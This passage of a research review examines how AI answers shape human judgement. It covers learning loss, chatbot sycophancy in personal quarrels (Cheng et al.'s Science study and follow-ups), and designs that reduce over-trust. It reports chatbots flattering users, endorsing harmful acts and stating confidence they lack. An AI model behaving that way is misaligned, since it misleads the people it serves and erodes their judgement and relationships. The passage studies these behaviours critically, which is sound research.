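None of these studies shows that articulate wording causes the loss. Researchers compared people with and without AI, or with different kinds of help, but they didn't give one group polished answers and another group the same answers in plain or clumsy wording. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students accept fluent, seemingly complete output without much thought, which would explain their survey results, but the survey didn't measure fluency.

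The limited evidence points more towards the availability of answers than towards fluent writing. Both tutors in the Turkish experiment ran on GPT-4 and could presumably write equally well, yet only the unrestricted one did clear harm. In the trial on fractions, people who asked for answers did worse than people who asked the same assistant for hints, although participants chose how to use it. The doctors who became worse at finding growths had used a tool that marks suspicious spots on a video image and writes no prose.

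Wording could still contribute indirectly. Confident, detailed answers raise people's belief in them, and people who trust AI more report using it more and thinking less. But an effect usually shrinks as it passes through several steps. Suppose better wording raised students' trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and suppose the arrows in the student survey really were causes. The effect on critical thinking would be:

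0.3 × 0.64 × (−0.41) = −0.08

That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This isn't an estimate of the real effect, because the starting figure is invented and the survey can't establish the other two. But it does show that even if AI use is strongly linked to weaker thinking, the wording of AI answers could have only a small effect.

Articulate answers might even reduce the harm, because a pupil who reads a clear explanation may learn the method, while one who just copies "x = 4" learns nothing about the equation. The danger is that pupils will think they have learned more than they have, as the smooth lecturer's students did.

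An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving three groups of pupils the same correct answers, one group with no explanation, one with a rough explanation and one with a polished explanation of the same steps. A fourth group would work unaided, and everyone would take a test without AI a week later. If the first three groups all did worse than the fourth by the same amount, the ready-made answer would be the likely cause. If pupils given the polished explanation did worse than those given the rough one, that would be evidence that the polished wording harmed learning.

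## Does AI advice make people less willing to repair a conflict?

People are less willing to apologise or make amends after a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel than after one blames them. Experiments with about 2,400 Americans support this fairly well. The approving and disapproving replies were equally fluent, so the difference came from the chatbot's approval rather than its prose. The experiments don't show that ordinary AI advice makes people less willing to make peace than neutral advice or no advice would, and the few later studies that make those comparisons are more reassuring.

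The main evidence is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. They studied "social sycophancy", in which an AI system excessively affirms a user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers that they did what was right for them. Preference training probably encourages social sycophancy.

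### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. GPT-4o sorted the replies by whether they approved of what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers calculated:

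endorsement rate = clearly approving replies ÷ (clearly approving replies + clearly non-approving replies)

For comparison, the researchers used answers to the same requests from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. The human approval rate was 39%, and the models averaged about 87%, more than twice as high. The paper calls the models' rate "48% higher", but the gap is 48 percentage points. A rate 48% higher than 39% would be about 58%.

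The formula leaves out replies that were neutral or only implied approval, because human annotators often disagreed about how to classify them. According to the preprint, these replies made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Clear approvals made up 39% of all GPT-5's replies and 12% of all human replies. By this measure, two of the smaller models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, were about level with humans, but the others still approved more often.

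The second set came from a Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster and told each model to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). On average, the models answered "NTA" 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

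The human rate on these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where the verdict was "in the wrong". A model that picked between the two verdicts at random would have cleared about half the posters, so the 51% alone isn't enough to tell flattery from poor judgment. The advice requests are better evidence of a bias towards the user.

The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of 47% of them on the same measure. The widely quoted figure of 49% seems to be the average of the three results, with the human rate counted as zero in the last two. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely than a human", which understates the gap on ordinary advice.

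In a letter published in Science in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the study's experiments established a causal link but questioned its comparison with humans. Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

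Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on what people expect of a chatbot. They had compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they reported similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether friends would differ from AI more or less than strangers do. A friend speaking face to face would probably be gentler than a Reddit commenter, so a chatbot may flatter people only slightly more than their friends do.

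### Do newer models flatter less?

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer ones: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used parts of ELEPHANT, a set of tests that Cheng and others had developed, to measure four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does |
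|---|---|
| Validation | Affirms the user's feelings or behaviour |
| Indirectness | Softens criticism or guidance |
| Framing | Accepts the user's description of the situation without challenge |
| Moral sycophancy | Clears whichever side of a quarrel is asking |

The first three can be appropriate, since someone who has behaved badly may still deserve sympathy. The fourth is better evidence of bias because it compares a model's answers to both sides. In one pair of stories, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother gives her side. A model that answers "not the asshole" to both counts as morally sycophantic. But the test allows only two verdicts, so someone who thinks neither person did much wrong might give the same answers.

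A model answering at random would clear both sides of blame in 25% of pairs. DeepSeek did so in 43% when Klem and Peters used its public chat page and in 82% when they used its programming interface (API) for researchers and software developers. More often, though, the public version was more flattering. In the largest gap, one version's odds of giving a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times the other's, enough to raise a rate of 30% to about 76%. Most research on sycophancy uses the API, so it may underestimate how much flattery the public receives.

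These tests show that the habit outlasted the 2025 models, but not whether it has grown or shrunk. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies with 60 standard messages and found no rise in sycophancy over time. The messages asked about decisions such as how to invest money, so the trend could be different for personal quarrels.

Papers also define sycophancy differently. Klem and Peters point out that among the models tested in both SycEval and ELEPHANT, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. SycEval mainly tests agreement with users' factual claims. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts a model as morally sycophantic if it clears either both sides or a single author whom the community blamed. So rates from different papers may not be comparable, even when they have the same name.

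### Imagined dilemmas and real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to test how this kind of approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In all four, the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one dilemma, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and when she hears the news she cries for the rest of the day.

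Each participant read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one. The approving reply told the man that he had handled things as cautiously as he could. The researchers produced the disapproving reply by having GPT-4o rewrite the approving one using the arguments of a Reddit user who had blamed the man. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how far they were in the right. They also rated how much they agreed with three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. Repair intention was the average of these three ratings.

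In the third experiment, people had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own past. To take part, they had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show or hurting a sibling by leaving them off a party list. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were instructed to remain polite and empathetic.

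The table shows the difference, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, between people who received approval and those who received disapproval. The percentages compare the two groups' average ratings.

| | People | Sense of being right | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, source label varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
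| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

All six differences were statistically significant. The 10% in the last row is the difference in average repair intention, which was about 4.2 in the approval group and 4.7 in the disapproval group, not the difference in how many people would apologise. Based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person in the approval group would be at about the 40th percentile of the disapproval group.

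The effects may have been smaller in the live chat because people knew much more about their own quarrels. They remembered how the other person had reacted and had probably already decided who was to blame, whereas people imagining the Christmas dilemma had only a paragraph and the AI's verdict to go on.

The messages to the other person gave similar results. Of the people who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the messages. The instructions also asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

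*In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary Science published with the study, states in its abstract that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". The evidence for judgments is good, but the evidence for behaviour is limited to unsent messages and people's stated intentions. Nobody checked whether anyone later apologised.

### Approval mattered, but tone and source did not

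In the first experiment, half the replies in each group had a neutral, machine-like tone, and half sounded like a close friend. The friendly version of the approving reply began "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." Tone had no significant effect on people's judgment of who was right or on their repair intention. With disapproving replies, a friendly tone raised repair intention by 0.12 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.43. Approval lowered repair intention by more than a point, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of tone, but not one as large as that of approval.

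This result counts against the idea that warmth makes flattery work. It is only indirect evidence about articulation, because GPT-4o wrote every reply and both groups read polished text. Polish therefore can't explain the gap between the groups, but the experiment didn't test whether a fluent "you did nothing wrong" persuades people more than a badly written one.

In the second experiment, participants saw only the neutral-toned replies, labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no significant effect on how right they felt or on their intention to repair the conflict. But when the replies were labeled as human, participants rated the source 1.09 points higher on moral trust (the belief that a source is honest and well-meaning) and the same replies 0.64 points higher on quality. People can therefore trust AI advice less than human advice and still be influenced by it about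 as much.

Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, perhaps because they took the reply as an impartial judgment rather than as kindness. However, the researchers didn't control who saw the adviser as objective, and some people may have called a reply objective because they already found it convincing. In written comments, participants in the live chat described the approving chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8%), so some evidently didn't notice that it had taken sides.

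If flattery is more powerful when a chatbot seems objective, making the chatbot seem less objective should weaken the effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, some people who discussed a real conflict with the approving chatbot saw a notice that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated the chatbot as slightly less objective and less trustworthy than people without the notice did, but the notice didn't detectably change how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the conflict. This isn't a strong test of the idea, because the notice lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations.

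### Less willing than whom?

Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from approval or from disapproval. Suppose people would rate their repair intention at 4.2 without advice. If disapproval raised it to 4.7 and approval left it at 4.2, the scores would match those from the live chat, but the approving chatbot would not have made people less willing to repair the conflict.

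The researchers say they left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the study had no group without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also object that the study doesn't identify the effect of talking to AI compared with deciding without it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) produced more neutral replies by having one model answer without instructions about whose side to take, then removing any approving language in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the approving AI did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral AI. This suggests that disapproval may have produced part of the earlier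 gap. But this experiment measured different outcomes, and people may feel less need to apologise even if they don't blame the other person more.

The two chatbots in the live chat were also more one-sided than most real advisers. The approving one suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one. Neither could suggest an apology or a phone call unless the user asked about it, whereas an ordinary chatbot might take the user's side and still offer to help write a message to the other person. To check that the approving chatbot was realistic, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, and those models approved at similar rates. But the earlier turns may have influenced them, since a model often continues in the direction a conversation has already taken.

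AI replies also vary in how much approval they give. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people read replies to conflicts at five levels of approval and rate their trust in the AI. Measuring how willing people are to repair the conflict at each level would show whether mild sympathy has any effect or only outright endorsement does.

Being less willing to repair a conflict isn't always bad. The researchers asked for quarrels in which reasonable people could support either side, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into feeling guilty. The harm is clearer in the imagined dilemmas, where most readers would probably agree that the man should apologize to his brother's wife. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when an apology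 is due.

### Does flattery make people dependent?

The word "dependence" in the title of the 2026 paper refers mainly to people's ratings of how likely they would be to use the AI again for similar questions. In both the first experiment and the live chat, these ratings were 13% higher after approval, and people trusted the approving AI 6% to 9% more. The ratings measure intention, not lasting habit, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone came back or coped worse without the AI. In Stanford's (2026) announcement of the study, Cheng worried that people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, which can't be tested in one session.

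In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an approving, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many involving questionable choices such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, users of the approving AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral AI.

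They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating their interactions with other people 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, was no different. The researchers think human company became less satisfying because the AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did. In a statistical analysis, the smaller gap between how well understood people felt by the AI and by their friends accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, but the researchers didn't vary that gap directly.

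In a separate experiment with 592 people, after one conversation with the approving AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Flattery could therefore affect quarrels indirectly, because people who then don't talk to that friend, partner or relative lose a chance to hear that they were in the wrong. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, and the researchers didn't track whether people had that conversation.

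People seem to enjoy this kind of approval. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to keep talking to the approving AI. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Decisions that affect other people

Conlon and Schwardmann studied actual choices. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to give another person and how much to contribute to a group fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision without using AI.

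The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user's leaning, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than no chat did. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

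They suggest this happens because people expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy in decisions with a correct answer. People who used AI less than once a week moved together less, which fits the idea that experience teaches users to discount flattery. In the number puzzle, by contrast, a chatbot's examples made people surer of a wrong guess, perhaps because the examples gave them no reason to doubt it.

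The result is encouraging for AI advice in general, but it is little evidence of whether AI makes people kinder. If people who wanted to give nothing gave a little and people who wanted to give a lot gave less, the two groups could move closer together without changing the average donation. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people gave about the same amount whether they had talked to a chatbot, another person or nobody.

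Quarrels may also be harder to advise on than these decisions. The rules of a giving task are the same for everyone, so the chatbot has the same information about them as the user, but in a quarrel it usually gets only one side's account. If the man at Christmas left out the miscarriage, even a chatbot that doesn't flatter users could tell him he had done nothing wrong.

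## What reduces over-trust, and at what cost?

Several changes to wording or design make people accept fewer wrong AI answers, but many of them also make people reject right ones. The most promising remedies are accurate sources and explanations that are quick to check, because they help people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of making them warier of all answers.

### Hedging the doubtful answers

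A hedge such as "I'm not sure" helps only if it appears on wrong answers more often than on right ones. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that people would judge answers more accurately if hedges matched the model's confidence.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that misplaced hedges can make people less likely to accept correct answers. People judged an AI worker's turns in a set of dialogues. When the researchers hedged only the worker's real mistakes, people accepted its correct turns about as often as they did without hedges (74% compared with 79%). When the AI placed its own hedges, 69% of them fell on real mistakes. Acceptance of those mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, though this could have been chance. Acceptance of the correct turns that the AI hedged fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers did not test that drop for significance.

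A chatbot that added "I may be wrong" to every reply would therefore not help people find its errors, and might lead them to ignore good advice. If it correctly told the man on a blood thinner to avoid ibuprofen but sounded unsure, he might take it anyway.

Current models place their hedges poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when nobody had asked them to state their confidence. For 100 answers, the published rates work out roughly as follows:

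| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11 | 33 | 44 |
| Right | 6 | 50 | 56 |

Someone who rejected every hedged answer would avoid 11 mistakes, lose 6 right answers and still accept 33 wrong ones. Models also attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed. A man who asks about "my blood thinner" without naming it could get a confident answer about a drug he doesn't take.

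Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises work by Harsha and colleagues, who found that models reported an average confidence of 94% however good or bad their explanations were. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need them most. Eikema and colleagues developed a training method that brings a model's hedges closer to its actual confidence, but it can't help with errors the model is confident about.

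### Hard-to-read text

If fluent text discourages thought, text that is harder to read might encourage it. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read them in a normal font got 1.90 right on average, and those who read them in a faint, hard-to-read font got 2.45. Three bestselling books reported the finding.

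Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. People averaged 1.43 right answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The plausible range for the effect ran from 0.06 fewer right answers to 0.05 more, so even a small benefit is unlikely. The hard-to-read font slowed people by about three seconds, but it didn't help even those who scored well on other tests of ability.

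The original result came entirely from one question, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the other font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich later reached the same negative conclusion in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (2020).

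These experiments tested reasoning problems rather than AI answers. But people find statements in a hard-to-read font slightly less believable, so using one would probably lower belief in both right and wrong AI answers.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Before chatbots became common, most experiments found that explaining an AI's suggestion did not reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offered a reason, which is that checking many of these explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. On this view people weigh costs against benefits, and a simple version of the calculation is:

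checking is worthwhile if: cost of checking < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of acting on the error

Suppose one answer in five is wrong, a check always finds the error, and acting on a wrong answer costs $5. Checking an answer is then worth up to $1 of someone's time. People are unlikely to read a pharmacology textbook for that, but they might read one highlighted sentence.

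Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. In small and medium mazes, the route made no detectable difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce overreliance, presumably because following them was tedious. Larger payments for accuracy did reduce it, as they did in some of the later experiments with chatbots.

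In the maze studies, a mistake by the AI appeared as a line through a wall, which is much easier to spot than a false sentence about ibuprofen. The explanations in those studies also always showed the AI's mistake, whereas a language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer. The studies show that explanations can reduce over-trust if they make errors easy to find, but a chatbot's paragraphs seldom make them easy to find.

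Another approach is to give people only part of an explanation and let them finish the reasoning. In two studies, with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a baseline condition, but full explanations reduced it more. This is a reason to give the full explanation when it would help people check the answer. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason it out alone, and otherwise relied on the AI. Partial explanations may therefore be least helpful to people who know little about the subject.

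### Sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw replies from a fictional chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Half of the replies were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot, and their average accuracy.

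| Reply contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a remedy should. Overall accuracy looks poor partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

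Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have been more accurate anyway.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the chatbot was wrong (5.43 out of 7, up from 4.92 with the bare answer). Some participants said that a reply seemed more credible just because it had links. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, but a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could gain the same credibility without giving people a way to check its answer.

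Contradictions within an explanation also seemed to reduce over-trust. In the Brazil question, the chatbot said yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight such contradictions, but they did not test this.

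### Labels and warnings

A label saying that AI wrote a text tells readers nothing about which of its claims are true. The 81-person experiment by Zhang and colleagues compared such a label with the panel that showed how many claims had support:

| | Accurate summary | Fabricated summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
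| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The label's apparent success in helping readers separate truth from fabrication is probably misleading. The fabricated summary with the label was about quantum computing, while those without it were about silk and matcha, so readers may have been reacting to the topic. One participant said the label "seemed like a warning vs being informative."

The panel did much better, but a working version would be far less accurate than the error-free one in the experiment. It would also be slow, since automatic scoring took 17 to 26 seconds per answer on average. And it could mislead readers who learned to look only at the panel, by marking a popular misconception as well supported or a new discovery as unsupported.

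General warnings have a similar weakness. Spearing and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that warning people in advance that AI can be wrong reduced their trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. The notice about flattering AI also did not change how people judged their own quarrels.

A simple reminder did better in one experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. For some people, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, those people resisted 56% of the bad advice, compared with 44% without the reminder, and used slightly more of the good advice (71% against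 66%). On the jars, the reminder made no clear difference to how well people separated good advice from bad. The experiment had only four questions, so it can't show whether people would come to ignore a reminder that appeared under every reply.

### When friction makes people discard good advice

Bo and colleagues also tested a version of the advice that left out the final answer. For the jars, people saw the AI's working but had to do the last calculation themselves. In the table, good advice means an AI estimate closer to the true number than the person's first guess, and any move towards the AI's number counts as using the advice.

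| Estimating the jars | Ordinary advice | Final answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Used good advice | 91% | 67% |
| Resisted bad advice | 15% | 43% |

Leaving out the answer therefore led people to resist 28 more pieces of bad advice in every 100, and to ignore 24 more pieces of good advice in every 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is good. If *a* is the share of good advice and both errors cost the same, the gains and losses are equal when:

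24*a* = 28(1 − *a*), so *a* = 0.54

If an AI's advice was good more than 54% of the time, people would do better seeing its answer. The trade-off was better on the logic questions. People resisted 63% of bad advice instead of 44%, while their use of good advice fell from 66% to 58%, a drop that could have been chance. The two errors may also do very different amounts of harm, since ignoring a correct warning about a blood thinner could matter more than ignoring a correct guess about jellybeans.

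A third version highlighted in red the words the model was least confident in. This helped people resist bad advice on the logic questions, but it didn't make them significantly better at separating good advice from bad on either task. A model can have low confidence in which of two synonyms to use but high confidence in the fact itself, so the highlighting may have drawn attention to the wrong words.

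Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people wait for the AI's advice, or answer before seeing it, also reduced overreliance without improving overall accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar result with a more accurate AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first of three experiments, people who had to request the advice did so for only 27% of the pairs. They did no better overall, and slightly worse when the AI was right, because they often went without its help.

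In the third experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They accepted wrong advice on 0.9% of the pairs of photographs, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. But the design doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. This happened on another 1.9% of pairs, where people saw no advice and had no reason to think again. Final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when people saw the advice from the start, a difference that could be due to chance.

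Questions may be a better form of friction than delays, because they can point people to the weak part of an argument. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) tested 204 people on whether they could judge if arguments about divisive subjects were logically sound. They spotted more of the flawed arguments when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. However, the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. A misleading question could steer someone as effectively as a misleading answer. Ghosh and colleagues provide stronger evidence for questions. Their participants relied less on faulty plans after answering questions about the plans' assumptions.

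### What developers ask of their models

The rules that AI companies publish for their models' behavior also address over-trust. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid flattery and to express no more or less confidence than they have. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help that teaches them.

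OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent document, also tells models not to be sycophantic. Its 2025 versions give a rough ranking of possible answers, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Most standard tests, by contrast, reward guessing over silence, so training a model to do well on them could work against this ranking.

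The evidence that models follow their written rules is mixed at best. Both companies' leading models guess at high rates, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for admitting ignorance. These rates don't prove that a model broke a rule, because a wrong guess may have had a good chance of being right. Models left three-quarters of their wrong answers unhedged, which suggests that their stated confidence is still unreliable too. Flattery also persisted in models released in 2026.

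Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing training to penalize unwarranted certainty and to collect more balanced feedback from raters on how models express doubt. This addresses a cause of over-trust that a written rule may leave in place. If raters still prefer confident answers, training can reward a model for hiding doubt even when its instructions tell it to admit doubt.

### Study modes

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar features. The chatbot asks what the student already knows, offers hints and checks understanding instead of giving a full solution at once. The Turkish school experiment offers some support for this approach, since a tutor with such safeguards avoided most of the harm that an unrestricted chatbot did to pupils' later marks.

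AI tutors designed by teachers can improve learning as well as avoid harm. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* cites an experiment in which students with an AI tutor built on established teaching methods learned more than twice as much as students in an active class, and in less time. Both that tutor and the Turkish one had instructions and materials for a particular course, while a commercial study mode is meant for any subject, so these results don't show that the commercial modes work as well.

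Students can also leave a study mode. A student who wants the answer to a fraction problem can switch to the ordinary chatbot and get it in seconds. A fair test would offer some students the study mode alongside the ordinary chatbot and others only the ordinary chatbot, let both groups use them as they wished, and compare everyone's marks in a later exam without AI. A test that kept students in the study mode would show how well it teaches, but not how much it helps students who are free to leave it.

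### Training users

*Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* also recommends teaching students how AI systems work, so they see chatbots as programs trained on data rather than as authorities. The advice is sensible, but the article is a position paper and doesn't test it. Zhang and colleagues cite Rheu and Cho (2025), who found that knowing more about AI did not reliably lead people to check facts.

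People can use general knowledge about AI to judge how much to trust it on average, but not to identify which answer is wrong. In earlier face-matching research by Kokje and colleagues, people followed the AI more when the researchers implied that it was highly accurate and less when they implied that it wasn't, although its real accuracy never changed. Publishing honest accuracy figures could therefore bring overall reliance closer to what a system's accuracy justifies. But the man with the blood thinner couldn't have used those figures to recognize that his reply was a bad one.

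Practice with immediate feedback is more promising. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, it taught students to discount a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's mistakes. In the maze studies, everyone practised with the AI and saw its errors before the main task, yet many still accepted wrong suggestions afterwards. Training would probably work better if it taught people a specific check, such as opening the source and finding the sentence that supports the claim. This would take class time, and people would still have to do the check when they were busy.

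### Why people may prefer less protection

People tend to like the designs that require the least effort. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues rated ordinary advice highest and found all three altered versions less helpful. They rated the red highlighting lowest, and said it made the advice seem less accurate and left them less confident. The evidence that people disliked the 2021 forcing designs is weaker.

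*Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* describes a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in smooth lectures but felt that they had learned less. They took the extra effort as a sign that the teaching was failing. A student might leave an AI tutor's study mode for the same reason.

This matters because companies use ratings and repeat visits to decide what to release, and ratings also shape the models through preference training. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated the quality of the justification in wrong answers at 5.44 out of 7 when the answers had both an explanation and sources, and at 3.90 when they had sources alone. People accepted 77% of the wrong answers with both and 68% of those with sources alone. A company that chose the higher-rated version would also have chosen the one that led people to accept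 more mistakes.

The higher-rated version can still be better for users, because it also led people to accept more right answers. If the AI were right 80% of the time instead of half, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of about 69% with both features and 65% with sources alone. People also like some forms of protection. They rated answers with sources well above bare answers, and sources reduced overreliance. A company could find such remedies by measuring how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject, alongside how much they like the product.
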